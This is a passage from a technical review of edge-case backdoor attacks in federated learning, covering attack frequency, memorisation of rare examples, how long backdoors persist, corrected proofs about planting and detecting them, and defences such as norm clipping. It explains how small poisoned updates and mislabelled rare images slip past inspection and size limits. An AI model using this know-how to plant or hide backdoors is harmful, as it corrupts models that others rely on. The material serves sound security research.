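| Wang and colleagues, one attacker every 100 rounds | 0.1% | 1 million |
| Shejwalkar and colleagues, ceiling for data poisoning | 0.1% | 1 million |
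| Shejwalkar and colleagues, ceiling for model poisoning | 0.01% | 100,000 |

Only the lowest attack frequency that Wang and colleagues tested falls within what Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic, and the evidence for the attack is weakest at that frequency. Even then, it matches a realistic share of attackers only on average. One attacker in a round of ten every 100 rounds shifts the model rarely but sizeably, while the same share of attackers with 1,000 clients per round would shift it very slightly in about 63% of rounds. Nobody seems to have tested whether the two have the same effect on an edge-case backdoor.

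An attack may still be possible under the ceiling for model poisoning if the server does not limit the size of updates. In a word-prediction experiment by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, model replacement had an average success rate of 50% when the attacker controlled eight of about 80,000 participants (0.01%). Backdoors in image models may need more participants. Bagdasaryan and colleagues also stress that operators keep updating a deployed model, so an attacker can wait to be selected and needs to succeed only occasionally.

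Part of the gap between research and practice comes from the small size of the simulations. With 200 clients, the smallest share of clients an attacker can control is 0.5%. Simulating a share of 0.01% takes at least 10,000 clients, and each would get only five of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images if they were divided equally.

More recently, Chen and colleagues have tried to make the setting realistic. They allow 1% to 10% of clients to be malicious, pick clients at random and rule out scaling. To show how much earlier assumptions matter, they consider a federation of 100 clients in which the server picks ten per round. They calculate that an attacker would have to control 71 clients to have a 99% chance of getting at least four into a given round. They also calculate that a particular client has a one in 100,000 chance of taking part in five given consecutive rounds.

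Those calculations make attacks look less practical if they need several attackers at once or an unbroken run of rounds. An edge-case attack needs neither, because a lone attacker can add to the backdoor in any round it joins. Chen and colleagues included it among the six backdoor attacks they re-ran under stricter conditions. Across all the attacks they re-ran, including some that only lower accuracy, results varied more between datasets and between rounds. Several attacks that had looked strong either lost their effect or visibly damaged the model. Even so, 1% is ten times the maximum that Shejwalkar and colleagues set for data poisoning.

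Chen and colleagues surveyed 14 federated learning platforms and found that 11 had no built-in protection against poisoning.

### When the clients are a few institutions

By contrast, a federation of banks, hospitals or archives has between two and 100 members, all of which take part in every round, according to Shejwalkar and colleagues. If one of ten equal members is dishonest, it supplies 10% of the updates in every round, which is the highest frequency that Wang and colleagues tested. A large institution would have even more influence where the server weights updates by the amount of data.

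The obstacles are legal and organisational instead. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that model poisoning is unlikely because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their software. They also found data poisoning completely ineffective in this setting, but again they tested only attacks on overall accuracy. *XFED* adds that such attacks typically need about 20% of the clients, and that institutions could hardly sustain a conspiracy on that scale. An edge-case attack does not need a conspiracy; the attackers Wang and colleagues tested all acted independently.

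If ten American archives trained a digit reader together, one employee with permission to edit labels could carry out the black-box attack on Swedish 7s without changing the training software. Shejwalkar and colleagues expect institutions to inspect their data and remove poisoned sets that are much larger than normal. This inspection would not catch the employee, because the attack used only 66 mislabelled images.

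## Why a model learns rare examples and keeps them

In the example of the ten archives, 66 mislabelled images could be enough because the other nine archives hold no Swedish 7s. Training on those nine corrects the model's mistakes on American digits, but it never tests whether the model reads a Swedish 7 as a 1.

An attacker's small changes can add up if honest training doesn't undo them. A classifier computes a score for each label and picks the highest. Suppose that for a typical photograph of a Southwest plane, the "truck" score is 3 below the "airplane" score. An attacker takes part once every ten rounds and narrows the gap by 0.4 each time, after averaging. If honest training doesn't change the gap, it falls to 0.2 after seven attack rounds, and the eighth changes the label to "truck".

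If some honest clients have correctly labelled Southwest photographs, honest training can widen the gap between attacks. At 0.05 per round, the gap grows by 0.5 over the ten rounds between attacks, which is more than the 0.4 that each attack removes, so the label never flips. At 0.02 per round, the attacker still succeeds but needs 15 attack rounds.

In real training, the steps vary in size because, with the usual training loss, an image changes the scores more when the model gives its label a low probability. If the score for "truck" is 3 below the score for "airplane" and no other label comes close, the model gives "truck" a probability of about 5%. A photograph labelled "truck" then has about 20 times as much effect as the same photograph labelled "airplane". The two effects become equal when the scores are level, so correctly labelled photographs have the least effect at the start of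 the attack and more as the backdoor takes hold.

### Common and rare targets under the same attack

Lycklama and colleagues compared common targets (ordinary 7s and green cars) with rare ones (Swedish 7s and Southwest planes) under the same attacks. In each round, 30 of 3,383 clients took part in the digit task and 40 of 100 in the CIFAR-10 task.

In one experiment the attacker took part only once and scaled up the update so that it dominated the average. This put backdoors for both common and rare images into the model. Honest training almost completely removed the backdoors for common images within a few rounds, but the one for Swedish 7s, which are rare, lasted at least 200 rounds. When the server limited the size of updates, the single attack failed for both common and rare images, so rarity did not help the attacker insert a backdoor quickly.

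Rarity did help an attacker who took part in every round. Under the same limit, the attack success rate reached 50% for the rare targets after the 75 and 500 rounds mentioned earlier, but stayed below 10% for the common targets throughout training. An attacker could overcome the honest clients' corrections on common images only by controlling many more clients. The attack on ordinary 7s had almost no success with two attackers among the 30 clients in a round, and passed 50% with eight. For green cars, the attacker needed half of the 40 clients.

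Lycklama and colleagues also used images of random noise as the target, because these are about as far from honest clients' data as an image can be. After a single attack without a limit, the model gave every noise image the attacker's label for many rounds before honest clients' training overwrote it. With an attacker in every round, the model learned to give almost all of the noise images that label in under 100 rounds, even with the limit in place.

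In another test, the experimenters added a pixel pattern to the common images. The attack success rate rose by more than 85 percentage points on the digit task and more than 25 on CIFAR-10. They explain that the pattern moves a common image into a new, rare group that honest clients have no examples of. This is plausible, but part of the gain could come from a fixed pattern being easy for a network to recognise. They could separate the two effects by giving honest clients images with the same pattern and the correct labels.

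### When honest clients hold similar images

Wang and colleagues ran this kind of test with rare images. They compared attackers who held all, half and 10% of the rare images. They gave the rest, correctly labelled, to about 2% of the honest clients when the attacker held half and to about 5% when the attacker held 10%. On all five of their tasks, two of which used text, the attack weakened as honest clients held more of the rare examples. They say this is because honest training on those examples "erases" the backdoor. They show the results in graphs without final percentages, but describe the attack as still relatively strong when the attacker held half of the rare examples.

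A rough count may explain why half was not enough. In the Southwest experiment, 2% of the clients is four, and the server picks each client about once every 20 rounds. If the experimenters divided the 784 training images between the attacker and honest clients, in ten rounds the attacker trained on 392 mislabelled images and honest clients on about 196 correctly labelled ones. In the 10% version, the attacker trained on about 78 and honest clients on about 353.

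An attacker who gives up 90% of the rare images also has far fewer to train on. This is a weakness in the design, because having fewer images could weaken the attack even if honest clients never saw the ones given up.

Dai and Li (2023) avoided this problem in *Chameleon* by keeping the attack fixed and changing only the honest data. In round 3,000 they replaced a CIFAR-10 model with one that labelled cars in front of striped walls "bird", then let honest clients continue training. When they removed the other cars from the honest clients' data, the backdoor lasted much longer. Removing birds made it fade sooner, and removing other classes made very little difference.

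Correctly labelled images that resemble the backdoor images therefore seem to be the main reason a model loses the backdoor. The result for birds is more surprising because it means correctly labelled data can also help the attacker. Dai and Li argue that images with the attacker's label keep reintroducing the backdoor to the model. If the same holds for edge cases, images of ordinary planes would weaken the Southwest backdoor and images of ordinary trucks would help preserve it.

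The amount of counter-evidence therefore varies. Swedish 7s may get less protection from ordinary 7s, since a network trained on MNIST already tended to misread Swedish 7s as 2s. This could partly explain why the digit backdoor took hold so much faster, although the two tasks also used different networks and numbers of clients.

### Why accurate models memorise rare examples

A training procedure that ignored rare examples would resist this attack, but it would also make more mistakes. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) treats each class as a mixture of many groups. Photographs of birds, for example, can be grouped by species and by whether the bird is in close-up, in foliage or against the sky. A few groups are common and many are rare, so in a training set of $n$ images, many groups have only one example.

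Learning the label of that one example will probably improve accuracy on future images if its group makes up about $1/n$ of all images, but will gain almost nothing if the group is much rarer. A single example isn't enough to tell the two cases apart, so the most accurate procedure has to learn the label in both.

Feldman calculates how much a model's error rate rises if it doesn't fit rare examples, using 50,000 groups and 50,000 training images. The group frequencies follow Zipf's law, so the tenth most common group is a tenth as common as the first. About 17% of the training images are the only ones from their group. Each of these that the model fails to fit raises the expected error rate by at least 0.47/50,000. For all 8,500 of them, that comes to 8 percentage points. Feldman gives a total of about 7, presumably because a model guessing among ten classes is right a tenth of the time.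 This is a substantial increase, since the best achievable error rate in this example is about 15%.

The same reasoning applies to wrong labels. If one ordinary 7 is labelled "1", the model does better not to learn that label, because thousands of other 7s are labelled correctly. But when the only Swedish 7 in the data is labelled "1", the other images may provide too little evidence that the label is wrong. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation, describes mislabelled images and useful images of rare groups as statistically indistinguishable during training. A learning procedure that rejected the attacker's images because they are rare would also reject rare images from an honest archive.

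Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang later tested the theory in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020) and found some direct evidence for it. Certain memorised training images significantly improved accuracy on test images that looked like them. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorisation also helps a model handle new combinations of rare features. But according to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), it is unclear how far the theoretical results apply to more typical datasets.

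Lycklama and colleagues use Feldman's theory to explain why a limit on update size does not stop a persistent attacker. The fit is good but not exact. Feldman measures how strongly a learning algorithm $A$ memorises the label $y_i$ of a training image $x_i$ by training with and without that image:

$$\text{mem}(A, S, i) = \Pr_{h \sim A(S)}[h(x_i) = y_i] \;-\; \Pr_{h \sim A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i) = y_i]$$

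Here $S$ is the training set, $S^{\setminus i}$ is the same set without image $i$, and $h$ is the trained model. Feldman counts a label as memorised if the difference exceeds a fixed value, such as 0.5.

Suppose we remove one of the 196 Southwest photographs, along with its rotated copies. The model would still learn from the other 195 to label such planes "truck", so it would probably give the missing photograph the same label, and that photograph's memorisation score would be close to zero. By this measure the model has hardly memorised any single photograph, because it has learned a rule about a small group of images. We would have to remove the whole group at once to see the memorisation.

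The theory also assumes that the learner has the entire training set. In federated learning, the attacker can leave, and training then continues without the mislabelled images. Feldman's argument explains why an accurate model would learn those images, but not how long it will retain what it learned.

Lycklama and colleagues suggest that limiting memorisation, for example by adding noise, would probably make it harder to plant backdoors for rare images. It can also reduce accuracy considerably. Feldman cites an experiment with differential privacy, which uses noise to limit the influence of any one training example. Accuracy fell from 99.2% to 98% on MNIST, but from 92.8% to 82.7% on SVHN, a collection of house numbers.

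### Room for a second rule

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, ask whether a type of model can learn a backdoor in addition to the rule it is supposed to learn. They measure this with memorisation capacity, the largest number of separate sets of irrelevant inputs that the model could label in any combination while still classifying ordinary data correctly with probability 1. For problems with two classes, they prove that an attacker who can alter inputs in certain ways can plant a backdoor if and only if this capacity, counted over the inputs those alterations produce, is at least one.

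A classifier with two features shows what such room looks like. Let the first feature be 1 for planes and −1 for trucks, and let the second measure Southwest paint. The classifier computes

$$\text{score} = 3 \times \text{shape} + v \times \text{paint}$$

and answers "airplane" if the score is positive. The paint feature is zero in every honest client's photographs, so the classifier does equally well on them whatever the value of $v$. The attacker can set $v$ to −4. A Southwest plane, with both features equal to 1, then scores −1 and becomes a "truck".

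In general, if a linear classifier has $d$ features and ordinary data vary in only $s$ independent directions, the capacity is at least $d - s$. Manoj and Blum also show that the capacity is zero when the classifier's boundary is a flat surface through the origin and ordinary data fill a convex region around it, because any shift of the boundary then misclassifies some ordinary inputs.

The two-feature classifier also shows how a backdoor could persist after the attack ends. In gradient descent, the standard training method, an image changes $v$ in proportion to its paint feature. Clean images have no Southwest paint, so training on them leaves $v$ as the attacker set it. In a deep network, however, the weights that respond to the paint also respond to other things, perhaps the red of a fire engine, and training on those can gradually disturb the backdoor.

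According to another of Manoj and Blum's theorems, the attack works with enough poisoned examples, however small their fraction of the data. But the proof assumes that the learner picks the classifier with the fewest errors on all the training data. In a federation of a billion phones, the attacker's share still matters, because federated averaging dilutes a rare client's update before the model has fitted that client's images.

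Their setting also differs from the edge-case attack in the attacker's goal. Their attacker wants to be able to alter almost any image of one class so that the model misclassifies it, whereas the Southwest attacker cares only about a few rare images. They also use "memorisation" for capacity beyond what the task requires, while Feldman uses it for something the task does require.

If backdoors use spare capacity, smaller networks should be harder to attack. Consistent with this, Wang and colleagues found that the Southwest backdoor was easier to insert into a wider network. Doubling the width roughly quadruples the number of weights in most layers. They saw the same trend in a model that classifies the sentiment of tweets, where the backdoor was easy to insert when the model represented each word with at least 100 numbers, and harder with 50 or 25.

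The smaller models were also worse at their main tasks, so the backdoor may have been harder to insert either because they had less spare capacity or because they were worse at learning in general. Dai and Li also found that backdoors from earlier attacks faded quickly in deeper networks, so a large network may be easy to backdoor and still lose the backdoor soon afterwards.

### How long a backdoor lasts

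Dai and Li measure a backdoor's lifespan from the round in which the attacker stops to the last round in which the attack success rate is above a chosen threshold. If the threshold is lower than the rate at which an unpoisoned model makes the same mistake, the backdoor might appear to last forever.

Some argue that honest training eventually erases any backdoor, even if the model never sees the backdoor's trigger with the correct label. Neural networks tend to lose abilities that they no longer train on, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. An experiment in *Hammer and Anvil* shows that a backdoor can sometimes be removed without such correctly labelled examples. One malicious client out of 20 had planted a pixel-pattern backdoor in a CIFAR-10 model. The experimenters removed it by training the model further on 2,000 clean images, none of which contained the pattern, using high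 learning rates and a cap on the size of each step. The method works best on weakly inserted backdoors, and ordinary honest training might be much slower because it usually takes smaller steps.

Step size probably also affects the edge-case results. In the Southwest experiment, the learning rate shrank by 0.2% per round, so by round 500 it was about 37% of its starting value. A backdoor may survive late in training partly because honest clients are taking smaller steps by then.

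*Neurotoxin* (2022) gives the clearest evidence that rarer examples do not always produce longer-lasting backdoors. It proposes an attack that changes only weights that honest clients rarely update. In one experiment, on a model that predicts the next word in Reddit posts, the ordinary attack's backdoor for Wang and colleagues' rare phrase "Roads in Athens" lasted 32 rounds, while two backdoors for phrases made of common words lasted 78 and 54. With the new attack, the rare-phrase backdoor lasted 122 rounds and the other two lasted 123 and 93.

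According to the paper's text, the improvement is largest for the common words, but its numbers show the largest gain for the rare phrase, so some of the results may be mixed up. If the numbers are right, one possible explanation is that "roads" and "in" are common even though the whole phrase is rare, so training on clean sentences that contain them could disturb the backdoor. The result also comes from a text model, and image classifiers may behave differently.

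More recent attacks last much longer than those of 2018 to 2022. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SPA*, report that conventional backdoors typically decay after 100 to 200 rounds without the attacker, while theirs still worked after 1,000. Their method makes the network represent images with the trigger much as it represents ordinary images of the target class. Dai and Li's experiment with birds suggests a similar approach, because honest training on the target class then helps to maintain the backdoor.

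*Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) describes a similar result on CIFAR-10 with non-IID clients. The attackers took part for 400 rounds and then left. Their backdoor remained stable for more than 1,000 rounds, even though the server ran a defence. Older backdoors gradually faded.

An attacker may not need to take part often to get a durable backdoor. *STAIN-FL* (2026), which tests contextual triggers in surveillance systems, found sparse attacks especially durable. These attacks lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.66% on average under plain averaging. Continuous attacks lowered it by 7.51%, above the paper's 5% threshold for detection.

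These three attacks show that an operator can't count on honest training to remove a backdoor within a few hundred rounds. But none of them relies on rare natural photographs, so we can't infer from them how long a backdoor for Southwest planes would last. For edge-case images, the longest lifespan in the experiments described here is the "at least 200 rounds" that Lycklama and colleagues reported for Swedish 7s. That may be long enough for an attacker, because the backdoor only has to survive until the operator releases the model.

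## What has been proved about planting and finding such backdoors

An experiment can show that one check for backdoors missed one attack, but only a proof can show that every check of some kind must fail. Wang and colleagues offer a theorem about planting backdoors and two propositions about finding them. According to the theorem, if small changes to the input can fool a network, a backdoored version of that network exists close to it. The propositions give reasons to think that backdoors are hard to find. The core of each result is correct once two errors are fixed, but the premises limit what the results imply about attacks that use Southwest planes and Swedish 7s.

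### From adversarial examples to backdoors

Suppose an attacker wants an unpoisoned network to give each of several rare images a particular wrong label, and could get all of those labels by altering each image slightly, with a change of norm at most $\varepsilon$. By the theorem, the attacker can then get the same labels from the unaltered images by changing the weights of a single layer, provided the network meets a certain condition.

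It applies to fully connected networks, in which each layer multiplies the incoming list of numbers by a matrix of weights and then sets negative results to zero. It also assumes that no layer's matrix stretches any list, so small differences between inputs stay small. The proof goes as follows:

1. Choose a layer and call its weight matrix $W$. Run all the images, clean and rare, through the earlier layers. Write $x_j$ for the list of numbers, or activations, that reaches the chosen layer from image $j$, and stack these lists as the rows of a matrix $X$.
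2. Do the same with the altered version of each rare image. Its activations are $x_j + e_j$, where $e_j$ has norm at most $\varepsilon$.
3. Look for a change $\Delta$ to the weights that leaves the layer's output for clean images alone, and gives each unaltered rare image the output that its altered version used to get. This means $\Delta x_j = 0$ for clean images and $\Delta x_j = W e_j$ for rare ones. The later layers then receive the same numbers as they would from the adversarial examples, so they produce the same wrong labels.
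4. Put the $e_j$ side by side in a matrix $E$, with columns of zeros for the clean images. The conditions become $\Delta X^\top = WE$. If the matrix $XX^\top$ is invertible, the smallest solution is $\Delta = WE\,(XX^\top)^{-1}X$.
5. Bound the size of each factor. $W$ contributes at most 1, $E$ at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{|D_{edge}|}$, where $|D_{edge}|$ is the number of rare images, and the rest exactly $1/\rho$, where $\rho$ is the smallest singular value of $X$.

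Multiplying these gives

$$\lVert \Delta \rVert \le \frac{\varepsilon \sqrt{|D_{edge}|}}{\rho}$$

The smallest singular value measures how close the rows of $X$ are to being linearly dependent. If a rare image's activations are almost a linear combination of other images' activations, $\rho$ is close to zero and the bound guarantees very little.

With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, 100 rare images and $\rho = 10$, the bound is $0.5 \times 10 / 10 = 0.5$. The theorem uses the operator norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a list of numbers, but the same steps bound the ordinary norm that a server would measure. In the Southwest experiment, the server shrank updates with a norm above 2, so it would not shrink a change of norm 0.5. But the server averages the clients' updates, so with ten equal clients, a lone attacker would have to send a change of norm 5, which is above the limit, to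 move the shared model by 0.5 in one round.

### Why distance from clean data helps

A layer with two inputs shows how a rare feature lets an attacker flip a label without affecting clean photographs. Suppose every clean photograph of a plane produces the activations (1, 0), and every Southwest photograph produces (1, $a$), where $a$ is the network's response to the paint. The layer's weights are (1, 0), so its output is 1 for both kinds of photograph, and an output of 1.1 would flip the label. Changing the first weight would also change the output for clean planes, so the attacker has to raise the second weight by $0.1/a$. This is an increase of 0.1 if the network responds strongly to the paint ($a = 1$), but 10 if it responds weakly ($a = 0.01$).

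The theorem's lower bound generalises this. For any rare image $i$ and clean image $j$,

$$\lVert \Delta \rVert \ge \frac{\lVert W e_i \rVert}{\lVert x_i - x_j \rVert}$$

The closer a rare image is to a clean image in the network's internal representation, the larger the change needed to plant the backdoor. Wang and colleagues see this as a reason to choose edge cases.

Their proof establishes the formula above, but the printed theorem's numerator is the layer's whole output for the altered image instead of the change in that output. The printed version can't be right in general, because in the two-input example with $a = 1$ it would require a change of at least 1.1, when 0.1 is enough.

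Even the corrected bound applies only to an attacker who uses this construction and keeps the classifier's output on clean images exactly the same. A real attacker only has to keep the predicted labels the same, so a smaller change might be enough. The preprint limits the claim to "this construction", but the conference version drops that qualification.

### A layer wider than the dataset

The fourth step needs the most scrutiny, because $XX^\top$ is invertible only if no image's activations are a linear combination of the others'. At most 512 lists of 512 numbers can be independent in this sense, so the chosen layer must have at least as many inputs as there are clean and rare images combined.

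The theorem doesn't apply to the network attacked in the Southwest experiment, unless "clean data" means a small sample of CIFAR-10. The network's only fully connected layer has 512 inputs, fewer than the 784 rare training images alone, and CIFAR-10's training images bring the total to 50,784. The other layers are convolutional, so the theorem doesn't cover them. They would be too narrow anyway, because none receives more than 16,384 numbers per image, going by the layer sizes that Wang and colleagues list.

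A NeurIPS reviewer raised this doubt because the activations of trained networks tend to be highly correlated. In response, the team trained a network with a layer 2,000 wide on MNIST and tested it on 1,000 randomly chosen images. The images' raw pixels spanned only 574 independent directions, but the first layer's activations spanned all 1,000, so the matrix was invertible. The condition can therefore hold when the layer is twice as wide as the number of images, but it must fail for the same layer on all 60,000 MNIST training images. The team also gave no value for $\rho$, and if $\rho$ is tiny, the bound is too large to be of interest even when the matrix is invertible.

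However, the condition is stronger than an attacker needs. A backdoor is possible however redundant the clean images' activations are, provided that the rare images' activations point partly in directions that the clean ones don't use. If the clean activations in a 512-wide layer vary in only 400 directions, the attacker can use the other 112 without affecting any clean image. This is the spare capacity that Manoj and Blum count in linear classifiers. The reviewer's point about correlated activations therefore undermines the theorem as stated, but the correlation may help the attacker. In a real network, clean images probably use the remaining directions slightly, so a backdoor there would change ordinary outputs a little.

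### Listed images and new ones

In the theorem, a backdoor exists if some set of weights gives every image on a given list, clean or rare, its listed label. The theorem does not cover images that are not on the list, including ordinary pictures and the new Southwest photographs on which researchers measure the attack success rate. A new photograph whose activations are close to those of a listed one will get nearly the same shift, because multiplying similar activations by $\Delta$ gives similar results. It is therefore plausible that the backdoor generalises, but how well depends on the network and the photographs.

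Wang and colleagues conclude that anyone who could protect a model from backdoors could also protect it from adversarial examples. This is true if "protect" means producing a model that has no backdoored version nearby, but an operator doesn't need such a model. A company that trains alone on correctly labelled photographs also has backdoored versions near its model, and it has little reason to worry about them because nobody is pushing the weights towards them. The theorem doesn't establish whether the server in federated learning can stop a client from pushing the weights towards a backdoor. It also assumes the clean images are known. To calculate $\Delta$ from the formula, an attacker would need the honest clients' images, which federated learning hides from other clients and the server.

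More narrowly, the theorem implies that where its condition holds, a harmful change to the weights can be small, so a server that limits the size of updates can't assume that small ones are safe.

### Comparing a network with the true labels

In Proposition 1, Wang and colleagues consider a defender who has a network $f$ and a function $g$ that always gives the right answer. The defender checks for a backdoor by checking whether $f$ and $g$ agree on every possible input. They prove that this is NP-hard by showing that anyone who could do it quickly could also solve 3-SAT quickly.

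A 3-SAT problem is a list of conditions on true-or-false variables. Each condition offers three alternatives, such as "A is true, or B is true, or C is false", and the question is whether some choice of values satisfies all the conditions. Most computer scientists believe that no method can solve every such problem quickly. The proof turns a problem with $m$ conditions into a network:

1. Each variable becomes an input $x$ between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for true. The first layer computes $\max(2x - 1, 0)$, which is 1 if the variable is true, and $\max(1 - 2x, 0)$, which is 1 if it is false.
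2. For each condition, the network adds up the three relevant numbers and caps the sum at 1. The result is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't.
3. The network adds the $m$ results, subtracts $m - 1$, and replaces a negative total with zero.

With three conditions, the output is $3 - 2 = 1$ if all of them hold and 0 if any fails. Inputs such as 0.7, which are neither true nor false, don't affect the argument, because moving each input to the nearer of 0 and 1 never lowers the output. Let $g$ be zero everywhere. Then the network differs from $g$ at some input if and only if the 3-SAT problem has a solution.

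The proof is sound, but it has little bearing on a defender's task. It establishes worst-case hardness, meaning that no quick method works for every network. The networks in the proof encode logic puzzles, and nobody has shown that a classifier trained on photographs is one of the hard cases. Similarly, programs routinely solve large 3-SAT problems from industry, although 3-SAT is NP-hard in general.

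Exact agreement with the truth is also the wrong test, because the Southwest classifier made many mistakes before anyone attacked it. A defender wants to tell planted mistakes from ordinary ones, and can accept an occasional error in doing so. Finally, even in the hard cases, a correct guess is easy to confirm. An operator who suspects that a model has been trained to mislabel Southwest planes can test it on a few dozen photographs of them.

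### A region too small to find

The other proposition, Proposition 2, is about gradient search. A defender starts from some input, calculates which small adjustment would most increase the disagreement between $f$ and $g$, makes it and repeats. This fails if the two functions are identical and flat around the starting point, because then no small adjustment increases the disagreement. The proposition is that a backdoor can sit in a region so improbable that a random starting point will almost certainly miss it.

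The proof in the preprint uses inputs with $n$ coordinates, each drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, like a picture of random grey noise. Write $\bar{x}$ for their average. The two functions are

$$f(x) = \max(\bar{x} - 1,\, 0) \qquad g(x) = \max(\bar{x} - \tfrac{1}{2},\, 0)$$

The first is zero for every possible input, and the second is positive when the average exceeds 1/2. Wang and colleagues state that the region where $\bar{x} \ge 1/2$ has probability at most $e^{-n/2}$. It is actually 1/2, because random noise is as likely to be brighter than mid-grey on average as darker. A gradient search from a random start would therefore succeed half the time.

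The error comes from applying Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to stray from its expected value:

$$P(\bar{x} \ge \tfrac{1}{2} + t) \le e^{-2nt^2}$$

The claimed bound corresponds to $t = 1/2$, but the region in the proof has $t = 0$. Raising the threshold in $g$ from 1/2 to 3/4 repairs the argument, giving $t = 1/4$ and a bound of $e^{-n/8}$. For an input with 3,072 values, as many as a CIFAR-10 image, the bound is $e^{-384}$, or about $10^{-167}$. The conference version of the proposition uses "vanishingly small" instead of "exponentially low" to describe the measure, and its proof is in the supplement.

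With the repair, the proposition is true, but a defender can easily detect the difference in the example by testing a single all-white picture or reading the network's one threshold. The assumption of uniform noise also makes ordinary planes count as edge cases, because a recognisable plane of any airline is extremely improbable among pictures of random noise. A defender would start the search from photographs. A trained classifier also isn't flat. Its scores shift with almost any change to a picture, which gives a gradient search a direction to follow. Experiments would have to show whether that search would lead from an ordinary plane to a Southwest one.

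### Backdoors with a secret key

Cryptographers have proved much stronger results about hiding backdoors, though for a different kind of backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a company that trains a classifier for a customer. It calls a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one appreciably better than guessing. This definition concerns the classifiers the company would actually deliver, not just the worst case, so it avoids the main weakness of Proposition 1.

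The first construction by Goldwasser and colleagues works with any classifier. The seller adds a component that checks whether the input contains a valid digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. If the signature is valid, the component changes the classifier's answer. In their example, a bank buys a loan classifier, and the dishonest seller tells paying applicants how to adjust the last digits of the amount they request. Without the key, finding even one input on which the original and backdoored classifiers differ would mean forging a signature. This guarantee assumes that the customer can run the model but not inspect it. For two simple kinds of network with a single hidden layer, Goldwasser and colleagues also hide a backdoor from a customer who can read every weight. The seller uses the prescribed training method and data, and tampers only with the random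 numbers used in training.

Two papers from 2026 extend the second result. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) take ordinary pre-trained image classifiers, add a faint pattern to some of the weights along a secret direction that involves only a few coordinates, and cover it with random noise. Telling the result from a clean network with the same kind of noise is at least as hard as Sparse PCA, the problem of deciding whether a cloud of random points is slightly stretched in such a direction. The backdoor worked on more than 93% of CIFAR-10 images carrying the trigger. But the hardness assumption is about layers that grow without limit, so it gives no definite guarantee for a layer of a particular width. Accuracy on clean images also fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and a buyer who knew what accuracy to expect might notice the larger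 drops.

In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa remove the limit on the detector's computing power. The seller picks a secret list of plus and minus ones, then draws random weights for the first layer that almost cancel on that list. Adding the list to any input barely changes the output, so the seller can produce very different inputs that the network treats as nearly the same. Even a detector with unlimited computing power gains only a small advantage over guessing, and this advantage shrinks as the first layer compresses its input more strongly. The result applies only to networks whose first layer stays random throughout training, whose later layers neither greatly magnify nor greatly shrink differences, and whose inputs are whole numbers in a fixed range. Bogdanov and colleagues also point out that, in one of the 2022 constructions,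 someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides.

None of these proofs carries over to edge-case backdoors. They depend on a secret that someone must use to alter the input, whereas the trigger for the Southwest backdoor is painted on hundreds of aircraft. They also assume that the attacker produces the whole model, but a federated client contributes only one update among many to a model that the server initialised. Goldwasser and colleagues doubt that poisoned data could produce an undetectable backdoor in their sense, because existing methods can detect the statistical traces that poisoning leaves.

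If a backdoored classifier must look accurate, the inputs that trigger the backdoor must be extremely rare in ordinary data, or a test on ordinary data would expose it. Edge-case attackers pick rare images for the same reason, which is the one real similarity between their attacks and the backdoors in these proofs.

Because detection can fail, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest ways to disarm a backdoor without finding it. One is to add random noise to each input, which can cancel the effect of a small, calculated alteration. This would not help when the trigger is a photograph of a Southwest plane, because the photograph contains no such alteration. Another is to make the trainer prove that it ran the training procedure correctly, with properly random numbers. A black-box attacker's client would pass this check because it does run the procedure correctly.

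### Detection as a statistical test

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, come closer to the edge-case setting, because their attacker poisons training data. Clean examples come from one probability distribution and poisoned examples from another, and the attacker replaces some fraction of the first with the second. A detector receives the trained model and some clean examples, and has to decide whether poisoning took place. Its error rate counts false alarms as well as missed backdoors. (According to Pichler and colleagues, almost all defence papers omit the false alarms, because they test only on backdoored models.)

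There is a proof that no detector works against every backdoor, even if the detector gets the whole training set and knows the clean distribution exactly. If the number of possible examples is infinite, every such detector does no better than a coin toss on some combination of clean data and backdoor. If the number is finite, a universal detector needs a training set of a certain minimum size. For pictures in CIFAR-10's format, with an error rate of 10% and an overlap of up to 1% between the clean and backdoored distributions, the formula for this minimum gives a number of images about 3,700 digits long.

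The theorem is about detectors that must work in every case, where the attacker can tailor the backdoor to the detector and the clean data can vary. It doesn't rule out a detector designed for mislabelled rare photographs, and Pichler and colleagues say explicitly that detection can succeed in particular cases.

They also prove that a detector with the training set and the clean distribution can succeed if the clean and poisoned distributions don't overlap at all. If examples are images without labels, this supports Wang and colleagues' decision to exclude images with probability zero, since a Southwest plane could turn up in clean data and a detector could not reject it from the image alone. But an example in this framework can include its label. A Southwest plane labelled "airplane" may be rare in clean data, while one labelled "truck" should never occur if the clean labels are correct.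 The attacker's labelled images therefore don't overlap with clean data and are detectable in principle.

To use this, someone would have to look at each image and its label and know that the two don't match. A federated server can't do that, so it has to use the size, position and direction of the updates to judge whether the training images were labelled correctly.

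## Filters that compare the size and position of updates

An update is a list of millions of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with millions of dimensions. The server can measure the point's distance from zero, called the update's norm, and its distance from the points that other clients sent. In 2020 Wang and colleagues tested their attacks against four defences that use these measurements and a fifth that adds random noise to the new model.

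### Shortening long updates

Norm clipping, which Sun and colleagues had recommended the year before, sets a limit $M$ and shrinks any update $\Delta_i$ whose norm exceeds it:

$$\Delta_i \leftarrow \frac{\Delta_i}{\max(1,\; \lVert \Delta_i \rVert / M)}$$

If $M$ is 2, the server divides an update of norm 6 by three, which keeps its direction, and leaves an update of norm 1.5 unchanged. It then averages the updates as usual. A server could instead discard updates with a norm above $M$. Sun and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows $M$ and stays below it, in which case the two versions do the same thing.

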